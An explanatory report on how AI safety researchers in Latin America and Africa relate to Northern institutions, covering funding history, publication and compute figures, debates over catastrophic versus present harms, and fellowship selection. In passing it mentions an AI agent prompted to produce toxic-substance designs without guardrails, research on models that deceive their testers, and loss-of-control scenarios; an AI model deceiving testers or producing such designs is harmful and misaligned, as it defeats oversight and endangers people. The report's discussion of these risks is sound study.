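# How AI safety researchers in the Global South work with, and apart from, Northern institutions

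## What choices does a researcher in the Global South face?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. One branch deals with catastrophic risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example because people lose control of it or because it helps someone make a biological weapon. Most of the organisations that work on this risk, including AI laboratories, fellowships, think tanks, university centres and funders, are based in North America or Europe. In this report, "Northern institutions" means these organisations.

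"Global South" is a loose term for the low- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, which differ widely from one another. China often counts itself among them, yet it builds frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), so a researcher's situation in Beijing differs in many ways from that of a researcher in Lagos or Lima.

Suppose a computer science student at the University of Buenos Aires reads about loss of control and decides to work on it. A local group with a couple of hundred members meets around the university. The student can take an introductory course in person, rebuild recent safety papers in code at a weekly workshop, and apply for a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members of the group have published on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and on whether debates between AI systems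 could help people supervise them. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick Off* announced a regional network that plans a public map and database of safety organisations, and career guidance for Latin Americans.

No university in Latin America has a technical AI safety laboratory with permanent posts and its own computing power. The Buenos Aires papers come from weekend research sprints and volunteer work. When the scholarship ends, the student can apply abroad, join a general machine-learning group at home and work on safety on the side, or help to create such a laboratory.

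A student in Ibadan, Nigeria, would find few people working on AI safety. Organisers there run courses on AI governance for researchers and officials, most of whom are new to the subject, and one organiser estimates that at most ten people in Africa do AI safety work. Oladimeji, who wants to connect African researchers with the wider field through a group called AI Safety Nigeria, argues that their efforts belong in the same conversations as those of the safety teams at Anthropic, an American AI company, and the fellows of GovAI, a British research centre, "not operating in parallel universes". This work is known as field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research field grows.

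### Three routes

In 2026 a Brazilian researcher mapped who was doing what about catastrophic AI risk in Latin America and sorted the work into three approaches. To "fit in" is to bring Southern talent into existing laboratories, fellowships and think tanks. To "build parallel" is to set up research capacity, computing power and AI models at home, on the theory that nobody can shape what they don't have. To "reshape" is to adapt Northern ideas, methods and institutions so that they suit the region and also influence the global agenda.

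A researcher who joins a Northern institution may move abroad or work remotely. Several Brazilians, an Argentine and a Peruvian work at Northern institutions, one of them at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Building can mean projects of very different sizes. A research group needs a few salaries, while LatamGPT, an AI model coordinated by a Chilean centre using text from across Latin America, needs a supercomputer. A government can also build an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models for risk and develops ways to measure it. These institutes mostly advise. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that the British institute cannot impose decisions on governments or companies, though both Washington and Brussels respect it.

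The map's best example of adapting comes from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, where researchers reworked red-teaming for Portuguese and for Brazil's minority groups. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully.

The Brazilian researcher prefers this last route and has an older name for it, *antropofagia*, or cannibalism. The word comes from the poet Oswald de Andrade, who wrote his *Manifesto Antropófago* in 1928, when Brazilian modernists were troubled over whether to copy European art or reject it. European chronicles had described the Tupi, an indigenous people of the Brazilian coast, as cannibals who ate their captives. Andrade embraced the slur and proposed that Brazilians swallow foreign culture, digest it and make something of their own. In the manifesto's most famous line, "Tupi or not Tupi", he pokes fun at Hamlet and rejects the choice between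 imitating Europe and keeping Brazilian culture pure.

As a metaphor for research policy, eating sets a demanding standard, because researchers must make something new from what they take in. Merely translating a safety benchmark into Spanish doesn't meet that standard, but a benchmark that uncovers a fault English-speaking testers missed does, because the laboratory that built the model can use the result too. The Brazilian researcher judges that Latin American AI bills do poorly by this standard, since nearly all of them used the European Union's AI Act as their template and left out its provisions on the most capable models.

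Researchers can combine these routes or take them in turn. The Buenos Aires group builds at home, but it teaches with help from BlueDot, a training organisation in London, and some of its members write papers with established researchers abroad. A proposal for a Brazilian safety institute combines building and adapting by changing the British and American design to suit a country that uses frontier models without making them. A person can also work at a Northern institution for some years and then return. But the routes compete for the same few people. Latin America's training programmes still mostly send their graduates outside the region, so an attempt at building can end up helping people join Northern institutions, whether or not the organisers intended it.

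### Where the field is

AI safety publishing is uneven across countries. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. Its *AI safety* page sorts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' organisations. The United States contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21 percent, and China to 6,772, or 12 percent. India came fifth with 2,327, just behind Germany and Britain. No African or Latin American country was in the top ten.

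India is the one large Southern research base on that list outside China. Its output grew almost sixteenfold over the period. Its articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones. Some of that gap must come from the Indian articles being newer, but age does not explain all of it. ETO also selects the most-cited articles from each year of publication, and these include about one American article in seven but only one Indian article in 23. Indian researchers now take part in large numbers but do not yet have much influence on what other researchers read.

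These figures describe a far wider field than the one the Buenos Aires student wants to enter. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used "a very broad definition" of AI safety and found articles with a trained machine-learning model, which produced some false positives. A headcount is a better guide to the narrower field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. In a field of about 1,100 people, the hiring decisions of a few organisations do much to determine who takes part.

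Southern researchers are scarce in research on AI bias as well as in AI safety, which suggests that a lack of interest in catastrophic risk does not explain their scarcity in safety. Bias is one of the subjects that dominate public debate about AI in Latin America, and many people there consider it more urgent than catastrophic risk. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which counted who writes research on AI bias, found 1,145 authors in the United States and 64 in India, which had the most of any country in the under-represented regions. The same imbalance exists across AI research generally, so changing topic would not remove it.

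Computing power is more concentrated than people. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, drawing on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined, including rich ones. Five American companies owned about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

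University of Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu checked the customer websites of nine large cloud providers and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. American companies ran 87 of these hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The method would miss a university's own machines, so it probably understates the computing power available to a researcher in São Paulo or Nairobi. A lot of safety research also needs no data centre. A student can download a small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and study it on modest hardware. But training a frontier model, or examining one from the inside before its release, is out of reach nearly everywhere in the South.

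When *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) appeared, Kenya was the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. The other members (Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia, France, Singapore, the European Union, Britain and the United States) already had institutes. The paper proposes an institute for all of Africa. No Latin American government belonged to the network in 2026.

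Fewer researchers are moving to where the people and machines are, even though all of this seems to favour joining Northern institutions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. The country still has more AI talent than any other. Visa rules are one of several obstacles for newcomers.

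### From growth to crisis to wider attention

Organised AI safety work in the Global South is recent. The oldest Latin American group dates from 2022, and the groups' first years were difficult. A Brazilian organiser spent a year searching for talent among university students and compared notes with dozens of people running similar projects in poorer countries. In 2023, the organiser divided the history of this work so far into three phases.

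The growth phase lasted until November 2022. Funding for experiments was fairly easy to get, and much of it came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. Organisers usually presented AI as one of several threats to future generations. This was a hard argument to make in countries where people already faced serious problems, so some organisers avoided it. They talked instead about how a rare disaster can undo ordinary progress, as the COVID pandemic had in schools and hospitals. The stakes seemed low because most of these countries had no clear role in advanced AI.

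Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and other funders slowed down too. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment among prominent figures in the movement made things worse. The organiser heard of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers that AI safety was unrigorous and something like a doomsday cult. Many projects froze. A young person who helps to pay the family's bills cannot easily wait through six months of uncertainty, and by the time grants arrived, some applicants had already taken other work.

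The third phase began in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Ideas that had sounded eccentric became easy to raise, and in Brazil even talk of human extinction reached the national news. But organisers now had to compete with many other people offering to explain AI to officials and journalists, and an organiser who made an amateurish first impression might not get a second meeting.

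The scheme draws heavily on Brazilian experience, and its author warned that it understates the differences between countries. It also covers nothing after 2023. Public attention has continued since then, but two of the best-known training programmes in Latin America have closed.

### An older account of the same relation

Scholars in the South were describing this kind of inequality long before AI safety existed. Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, called it "extraversion", meaning that African science faces outward. In essays such as *Scientific Dependence in Africa Today* (1990), Hountondji compared colonial science to colonial trade. Collectors gathered data in Africa as raw material, scholars in Europe turned it into theory, and the theory came back as a finished product. After independence, African researchers still relied on European and American equipment, libraries and journals,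 still travelled north for their most serious work, and tended to choose questions that interested Northern readers more than the people around them.

The sociologist Syed Farid Alatas uses the term academic dependency for the reliance of scholars in poorer countries on the questions, money, journals and recognition of richer ones. *Academic Dependency and the Global Division of Labour in the Social Sciences* (2003) lists its forms, including dependence on foreign ideas, on the journals and publishers that carry them, on aid for research, and on Western demand for the skills of scholars who emigrate. Alatas also describes a division of labour in which scholars in a few powerful countries produce theory and study the whole world, while scholars elsewhere supply case studies of their own countries. An AI safety student in Buenos Aires would recognise most of this. The argument is awkward for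 researchers who adapt Northern work, because a Brazilian who tries out a Northern safety test in Portuguese may only be supplying the local case for somebody else's theory. But dependency is a claim about where questions come from, and a question first asked in California can still matter in Ibadan if advanced AI endangers people there as much as people in San Francisco.

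## Should catastrophic risk come first for researchers in the South?

Hountondji and Alatas would ask who decided that catastrophic risk was the question to work on. Critics of AI safety go further, arguing that AI already harms people in the South and that those people lose out whenever researchers, grants and summits are devoted to a disaster that may never happen.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, are the best-known critics of putting catastrophic risk first. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian map of the region's work, summarises this school's view that talk of extinction takes attention, funding and legitimacy away from the study of systems already in use, and serves an agenda that makes sense mainly in Silicon Valley. Okolo (2025) makes a similar criticism in *A new writing series*, which introduces essays on AI safety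 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Okolo thinks the field favours abstract scenarios over harms to marginalised communities, and describes the international AI safety summits as exclusive forums.

Some present harms are well documented. One Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for welfare risks, and an Eticas Foundation audit found that the model mostly detected poverty. The city of Buenos Aires could lawfully use its facial recognition system to search only for listed fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found searches on more than 15,000 other people, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report both cases in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* and complain that the new AI safety institutes, which concentrate on frontier models, have "no tools for AI's present". They write for Eticas, which would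 gain from more demand for audits, but the Buenos Aires evidence came from a lawsuit that other organisations brought.

The harshest criticism of putting catastrophic risk first came from Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student of Māori descent, in Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*. Kereopa-Yorke called AI safety a "technological theology" whose followers fear digital gods while real seas rise over Pacific islands and data centres use up scarce water, and asked, "Safety for whom? Safety from what? Safety where?" *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds the economic complaint that existential-risk talk among the wealthy draws more capital into the digital economy while the wealthy remain "ignorant of actual suffering".

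### What the objection assumes

This objection to putting catastrophic risk first holds only if money, attention and skilled people are scarce, and talk of extreme risk actually draws away some that would otherwise go to present harms. The neglected harms must also weigh heavily on the South and matter more than a catastrophe that may never happen.

Whether present harms matter more than catastrophic risks is partly a moral question about how to weigh people who suffer now against people who might suffer later. It also depends on how likely catastrophe is. Two people with the same moral views will set different priorities if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in a million. The rest of the objection is factual, and researchers have begun to check it.

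Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about present problems such as bias, some read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than extinction.

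One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce this result.

These experiments don't settle the matter, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as if they do. All the participants were in the United States or Britain. The experiments measured opinions after participants saw a few headlines, and quite different pressures may shape a foundation's grants, a minister's agenda or a Kenyan student's choice of thesis. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, still lists funding, expertise and institutional agendas as open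 questions.

Rough evidence, all of it American, suggests that funding for work on AI's present harms did not collapse after public worry about extinction surged in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, following a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. Ford also increased its yearly support for the research institute that Gebru founded. In November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The funders may have planned some of this before the surge, and nobody knows what they would have given without it.

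Displacement looks more plausible in diplomacy. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extreme risk. The organisers had said beforehand that national governments and existing international processes could best handle bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable for a government with plenty of diplomats, but a government that can follow only one or two such processes has to choose among them.

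Critics also claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which crowd out concern for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

Catastrophic-risk research is unlikely to be the cause of the shortage of money in the South. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and less than 0.5% of that is for oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. They blame the shortage of audits on funders who pay for AI systems without requiring anyone to check them. Moving money from catastrophic risk to AI ethics might not help the South much, because Northern institutions dominate that field too. Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025)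 describes a study of nearly 6,000 publications in which 44 of the top 50 institutions were in Europe or North America and none were in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa.

If concern about extreme risk displaces other work in the South, it probably does so by taking up skilled people's time rather than money. Foreign donors with a particular interest in catastrophic risk pay for most of the work on it in Latin America, and they would probably not have paid for audits of Brazilian hospital software instead. But an engineer in Ibadan who spends five years on loss of control can't spend those years on hospital software, and there may be few others to take the job.

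### The case for working on it anyway

A disaster that began with a frontier model might spread beyond the country that built the model, and some researchers in the South are among those warning of this. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a talk by Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a Ghanaian company. Akogo had prompted an AI system called the Moremi Bio Agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails, and it produced designs. Making and spreading a toxin takes much more than a computer design, so the demonstration doesn't show how large the danger is. Akogo worried that someone could already use such technology to make something that no one was prepared for.

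Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, an African policy research organisation, said at the same event that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". But Timcke agreed with Akogo that Africa must not neglect the subject. Neither speaker seems to have felt a need to choose between the two concerns.

Crime is another case where they overlap. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the Brookings audience about scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people work as operators. The centres cost Americans alone billions of dollars a year. Models that clone voices or automate fraudulent emails could make the scams more effective, and later models could give criminals and terrorists hacking skills they now lack. Testers in London or San Francisco need to learn from people who know how the gangs operate, many of whom live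 in Southeast Asia, to judge how serious these threats will become.

Weak institutions could make a catastrophe worse. A health service that struggles in an ordinary year, for example, would have little capacity left to respond to an engineered epidemic. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found that only 26.8 percent of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote it, leads the ILINA Program, which trains early-career African researchers in AI safety. In 2024, Abungu and colleagues argued that countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI. The African agenda cites that work when it warns that AI's risks may be more severe in countries that already have other vulnerabilities and few resources.

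Present harms can make catastrophes more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. During the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false stories led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. AI makes such stories easier to produce, though it wasn't needed then. Someone who studies disinformation in Kinshasa may therefore also be doing useful work on pandemics.

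People who want Southern researchers in the field also argue that developing countries can influence the rules for frontier AI, perhaps by brokering agreements between larger powers, as Brazil has done in climate negotiations. So far this is mostly a hope. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* expresses the same hope, but describes the region's countries as consumers with little leverage over how companies release their models.

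Some of the work has separate benefits. Research on whether a frontier model deceives its testers won't help a child with an inaccurate welfare score, and correcting the score won't prevent a pandemic. In such cases, the disagreement over whether catastrophic risk is a distraction is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. Critics would be unlikely to call the subject a distraction if they came to believe that AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing billions, and a safety researcher who came to think the chance negligible would work on something else. The critics are right, though, that researchers in a country with few specialists should ask how else they could use their skills at home.

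### Losing control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover. This account of catastrophe sounds more familiar in the South than a machine uprising does.

They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also have influence because the systems need them. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

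If AI became a cheaper substitute for people in most kinds of work, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and states would feel the same pressure from rival states. As workers earned a smaller share of income, their wants would have less influence on what the economy produces. Governments that taxed AI profits and policed the streets with machines would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Because these states rely less on taxing their citizens, the citizens tend to have less say in politics.

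Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Even the obvious remedy, having the state support everyone out of AI profits, can backfire by giving the state more power over its citizens and leaving them less able to influence it. In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably but decide very little. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling.

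The argument requires AI that can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power.

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* calls gradual disempowerment "structurally the same dynamic" as economic dependency. Dependency theory grew out of the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America after the Second World War. Schmidt (2018), in *Latin American Dependency Theory*, explains that thinkers such as Raúl Prebisch and Andre Gunder Frank looked for the causes of the region's underdevelopment in its place in the world economy. The theory then fell out of fashion. Musello (2025), in *(Re)reading dependency*, describes joining a reading group to recover the theory, because Latin Americans were arguing about technological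 dependency while hardly mentioning it.

Much of the comparison holds. In both accounts, a country can keep its parliament and elections while important decisions move elsewhere. A writer in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian cited a 1972 speech by Chile's president, Salvador Allende, as an example of "the gradual erosion of public influence over economic matters", a phrase that would fit easily into Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Economic and political power also reinforce each other in both accounts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes this happening in AI today, as investment and authority over the rules concentrate in the same few countries while others adopt systems designed for somewhere else. Researchers in oil-exporting countries may even have an advantage here, because they have seen how a government behaves when it doesn't depend on taxpayers.

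The comparison does not hold for labour. Colonial economies were brutal, but they depended on people to work in them. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) suggests that a highly automated economy might need only a poor country's land and minerals, and calls this a move from exploitation to exclusion. A government could still use its copper as leverage by withholding it, but miners whose work was no longer needed would lose the leverage they had from being able to strike.

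Dependency and gradual disempowerment also differ in who benefits. Dependency enriches foreign companies and local elites. In the extreme form of gradual disempowerment, no human group stays in charge, so people in San Francisco lose along with people in Lagos. The future that Lechuga López and Lara think most plausible is closer to dependency. Well-connected people everywhere grow richer, including elites in the South, while street traders and small farmers are left out because they have no records that an AI system can check when it decides on loans, insurance or contracts. Without loans they do less recorded business, which makes them even harder for the system to assess. Lechuga López and Lara don't test this hypothesis, but the process they describe would not require AI that can do everything.

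Remedies for dependency can make disempowerment worse. The usual remedy is to own more of the industry, which in AI means building domestic models and data centres. But a government that uses its own AI to replace workers and officials may depend less on its citizens as well as on Californian companies. Kulveit and colleagues also start from societies that serve their people fairly well, which many people in the South would not say of their own. The two problems are related enough for one researcher to study together, but a policy that helps with one still needs to be checked against the other.

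### How officials and students hear it

Oladimeji, the organiser in Ibadan, holds an appointment with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and discusses AI with Nigerian officials. They respond badly to talk of existential risk, which they find abstract and Western, and see as somebody else's problem. They pay attention at once to the prospect of a second, economic colonisation, in which Nigerian data and labour make money for San Francisco while Nigeria suffers the disruption.

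Oladimeji's courses get a warmer response, and participants who work through loss of control and other catastrophic risks tend to ask why nobody had shown them the material before. People who sign up for a course are a friendlier audience than officials in a meeting, but the contrast still suggests that the label puts people off more than the subject does.

In the months after FTX's collapse, professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. They had a different objection, about rigour and reputation. An older objection about economic development may last longer. The Brazilian organiser who reported the warnings noted that Brazilian presidents of both left and right have treated environmental protection as a luxury of developed countries that holds back poorer ones. AI safety can seem like another such luxury. Brookings' *AI safety and security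 can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues the opposite, that spending on safety supports long-term development.

Changing the pitch can change what officials do. An official who hears mainly about sovereignty may conclude that the country should build AI faster, and the organiser warned that even safety campaigns about "bridging the gap" with leading countries could intensify the race between the United States and China. These accounts come from a few well-placed people, and running a version of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment in Lagos or São Paulo would help check them.

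### What counts as AI safety

Part of the disagreement is about words. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation told the Brookings webinar that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". The obvious choice, *seguridad*, also means "security".

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* defines AI safety as the science of the dangers that frontier models pose, including ethical, economic, environmental and security harms as well as technical failures and existential risk. It separates immediate dangers from remote, potentially catastrophic ones. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, a directory for people entering the field, describes its lists of courses, events and communities as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI". This is a narrower use of the term, though one directory doesn't represent every Northern group.

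The African definition includes existential risk, so it covers everything in the directory's definition and much more. The paper's examples go beyond its own definition, which covers frontier models. They include facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, which don't need a frontier model to work.

The two traditions can also mean different things by "loss of control". Research ICT Africa's summary of the African agenda lists it with militarisation under malicious use, as a possible result of people abusing AI. Northern researchers more often mean that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended, even when its developers and users mean well. A defence ministry could adopt strict rules for its own drones and believe it had dealt with loss of control, without having done anything about AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

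Definitions also affect who belongs to the field. The broad definition lets the auditors who examined the child-welfare model call themselves safety researchers and apply for safety grants. The narrow one excludes them, along with most people who work on AI's harms in Africa or Latin America. But a broad definition also makes it easy for a ministry to claim progress on AI safety after a few workshops on bias, even if it has no plan for a catastrophe. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program gave the Brookings audience a definition between the two, covering research and action to prevent societal harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow as the systems advance. It would include AI-assisted scams, which better models are likely to make worse, but probably not the cameras in Bulawayo.

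## How does a researcher get into a Northern institution?

To join a Northern institution, a researcher usually has to work on AI safety in the narrow sense. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, is for people "working to understand and mitigate catastrophic risks from frontier AI systems".

Before getting a job, newcomers usually take an introductory course, do some research at a weekend hackathon or on a part-time remote project, and then complete a full-time fellowship of two or three months. Fellows whose projects go well can apply for an extension of up to a year and look for a job during the extension or afterwards. Some people skip steps, and the fellowships don't require the earlier ones.

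### From a first course to a job

Introductory courses select mainly for interest and spare time, and the students in Buenos Aires and Ibadan can both find one nearby. But finishing a course is only weak evidence that a person can do research. A hackathon is the quickest way to get some more, since it takes a weekend and leaves the student with a short piece of work to show people.

A part-time remote project is harder to get, because an experienced researcher has to agree to supervise it. For a student whose professors are unknown abroad, the supervisor may matter more than the results, since the supervisor can later write a reference. The project also takes months of evenings, which not every student can spare.

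Selection is probably hardest for full-time fellowships, though their formal requirements don't exclude applicants from unknown universities. In 2025, ERA's only formal requirement was a minimum age of 18. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, has taken first-year undergraduates and experienced professionals without degrees. MATS, a larger programme in Berkeley and London, doesn't require previous experience in AI safety.

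The selection process can still work against someone with few connections. ERA begins with essay questions. Ogar (2026), who lists opportunities for young people, writes that Pivotal's written application takes one to two hours, and that shortlisted candidates then do a video interview, a task designed by the mentor and a personal interview. GovAI, the British research centre, asks for a written application and a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning, then a paid work test, an interview and reference checks, according to After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*.

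Work tests help applicants with unfamiliar CVs, because an assessor can judge an answer without having heard of the applicant's university. But at Pivotal, applicants get the mentor's task only if their written application passes, so a student from Ibadan who would do very well on the task may never see it.

References are a more awkward requirement. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, staff may contact an applicant's referees and send them a form instead of asking for a letter. The form helps a Nigerian lecturer who has never written an American-style recommendation, but not much if the lecturer has never seen any safety research and can't judge how likely the applicant is to do it well. Mentors will also trust a referee more easily if they know the referee's work.

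MATS also forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular form allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule. The rule applies to all applicants but is harder on those writing in a second or third language.

These are all inferences from the rules. Finding out where Southern applicants drop out would require figures on applications and acceptances by country at each stage.

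Fellows who apply to extend their fellowship usually succeed. MATS grants extensions of six to twelve months to about 80 percent of the fellows who apply, and Pivotal accepted about 90 percent of extension requests in a recent cohort. MATS requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who began without connections needs the support of only one person, who has already watched them work for weeks.

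The last step is a job, and the programmes' own lists of former fellows show that these jobs are mostly in the North. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people out of more than 200. Nearly all of them work for organisations in Britain or North America, including the British AI Security Institute, RAND, GovAI and Apollo Research. ERA chose these people because they had done well, and it lists their employers but not their nationalities.

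### How MATS chooses and what becomes of its fellows

MATS is a fully funded 12-week programme with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller research groups. Applications for its next cohort, which starts on 19 January 2027, closed on 6 September 2026.

Selection has two stages. Applicants first choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, policy and governance, or biosecurity. Those who get through then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer in early to mid-November.

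The design gives mentors a lot of power. They are choosing people to supervise for at least an hour a week, and someone who can start work immediately is more useful to them than someone equally talented who needs a month of preparation. Applicants from universities with an AI safety group have often done that preparation already. But an unknown applicant doesn't have to impress a whole committee, and one mentor who has an unusual project may be enough.

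MATS says it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", and welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. For policy, it especially wants people with a background in areas such as national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, or nuclear policy. A Kenyan official who has spent years on data protection could fit, but would have to explain how that experience is relevant, while someone from a Washington think tank would not.

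When it recruited for the summer of 2026, MATS reported that all nationalities were eligible and that roughly half of its fellows were international. Those international fellows could be Canadian or German as easily as Kenyan. If most of them came from rich countries, MATS could be very open to foreigners and still do little for the South. Only a count by country would show how many came from the South.

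By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni, and 75 percent of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. According to an earlier call, made when MATS had 446 alumni, the share was about 80 percent. Around one in ten had co-founded a start-up in the field.

These numbers describe people whom MATS had already picked for their ability and interest, and many might have found work in the field anyway. They are also averages across all alumni, regardless of nationality. A Nigerian fellow who finishes in London may need a new visa to take a job there, while a British fellow can start right away. The share of Southern alumni who stayed in the field could therefore be lower than 75 percent, or it could be higher if the ones who overcame so many obstacles were unusually determined.

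### Fellowships with other designs

ERA lasts ten weeks, takes fellows in technical safety, AI governance and the technical side of governance, and offers help with visas. Pivotal has about 25 fellows at a time, each with an outside mentor and a research manager who helps them plan their project and career. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* allows remote participation only in exceptional circumstances. Pivotal's former fellows have gone to GovAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's institute, and some have founded their own organisations.

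Both programmes ask people to come to England and then look for the next position. Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for people around the world, tried to connect the two steps. Its *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* invited people with a scientific or technical background to spend three to six months at an established organisation. Hosts included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the research groups FAR.AI and Conjecture, and the British AI safety institute. Fellows who did well could expect a good chance of staying on full-time.

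This is close to what a talented engineer in Lagos or Lima needs, since the host sees the person's work and may have a job to offer. But the entry requirements were stricter than those in Cambridge or London. Impact Academy wanted a record of excellence, programming experience (such as more than a year in a professional job) and a strong background in machine learning, which an applicant could show with full-semester university courses, large projects or publications. It encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every requirement, but a student whose university offers no full course in machine learning would start at a disadvantage.

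Anyone who referred a successful candidate earned $2,000. The payment may have brought in people recruiters in California would have missed, or it may have favoured applicants who already knew somebody in the field. The number of Southern fellows the hosts later hired would be a good test of the design.

Placements also depended on visas. Fellows whose visas were late could start from shared offices at AI safety hubs elsewhere, but this would not help anyone who was refused a visa.

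### What rejections can show

One person from Africa who was moving into AI safety policy wrote on an effective altruism forum about repeated rejections from fellowships and mentorship programmes. International jobs had also been extremely hard to find, and the writer had begun to wonder whether location was part of the reason. The writer asked for mentors to help people from poorer countries with gaps in their knowledge and contacts, junior or volunteer roles that require little experience, and more work that people can do without moving, but didn't want anyone to lower their standards. One commenter suggested a virtual conference, a mentoring group and a job board with more accessible roles.

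An account like this is good evidence of what the path feels like from far away and which kinds of help are hard to find there, but it can't establish why the programmes rejected the applicant. Selective fellowships also reject plenty of Americans, some repeatedly, and applicants seldom learn the reason. People who gave up after one attempt, or who got in on their first, are less likely to write about their experience.

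A stronger study would compare applicants with equal scores on the same work test to see whether those from Lagos received fewer offers than those from London. If they did, the programme would have a bias to correct. If the Lagos applicants were doing worse on the test, better preparation would help more. The fellowships have the records to check this, and GovAI would be well placed to do it because it gives both a reasoning test and a work test.

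### Who can enter the United States

A researcher offered a place in Berkeley also has to be able to get there. MATS provides J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors, including visiting researchers. Visa holders have to take part full-time, so a fellow who needs a visa but can only manage 20 hours a week has to work remotely or from Britain.

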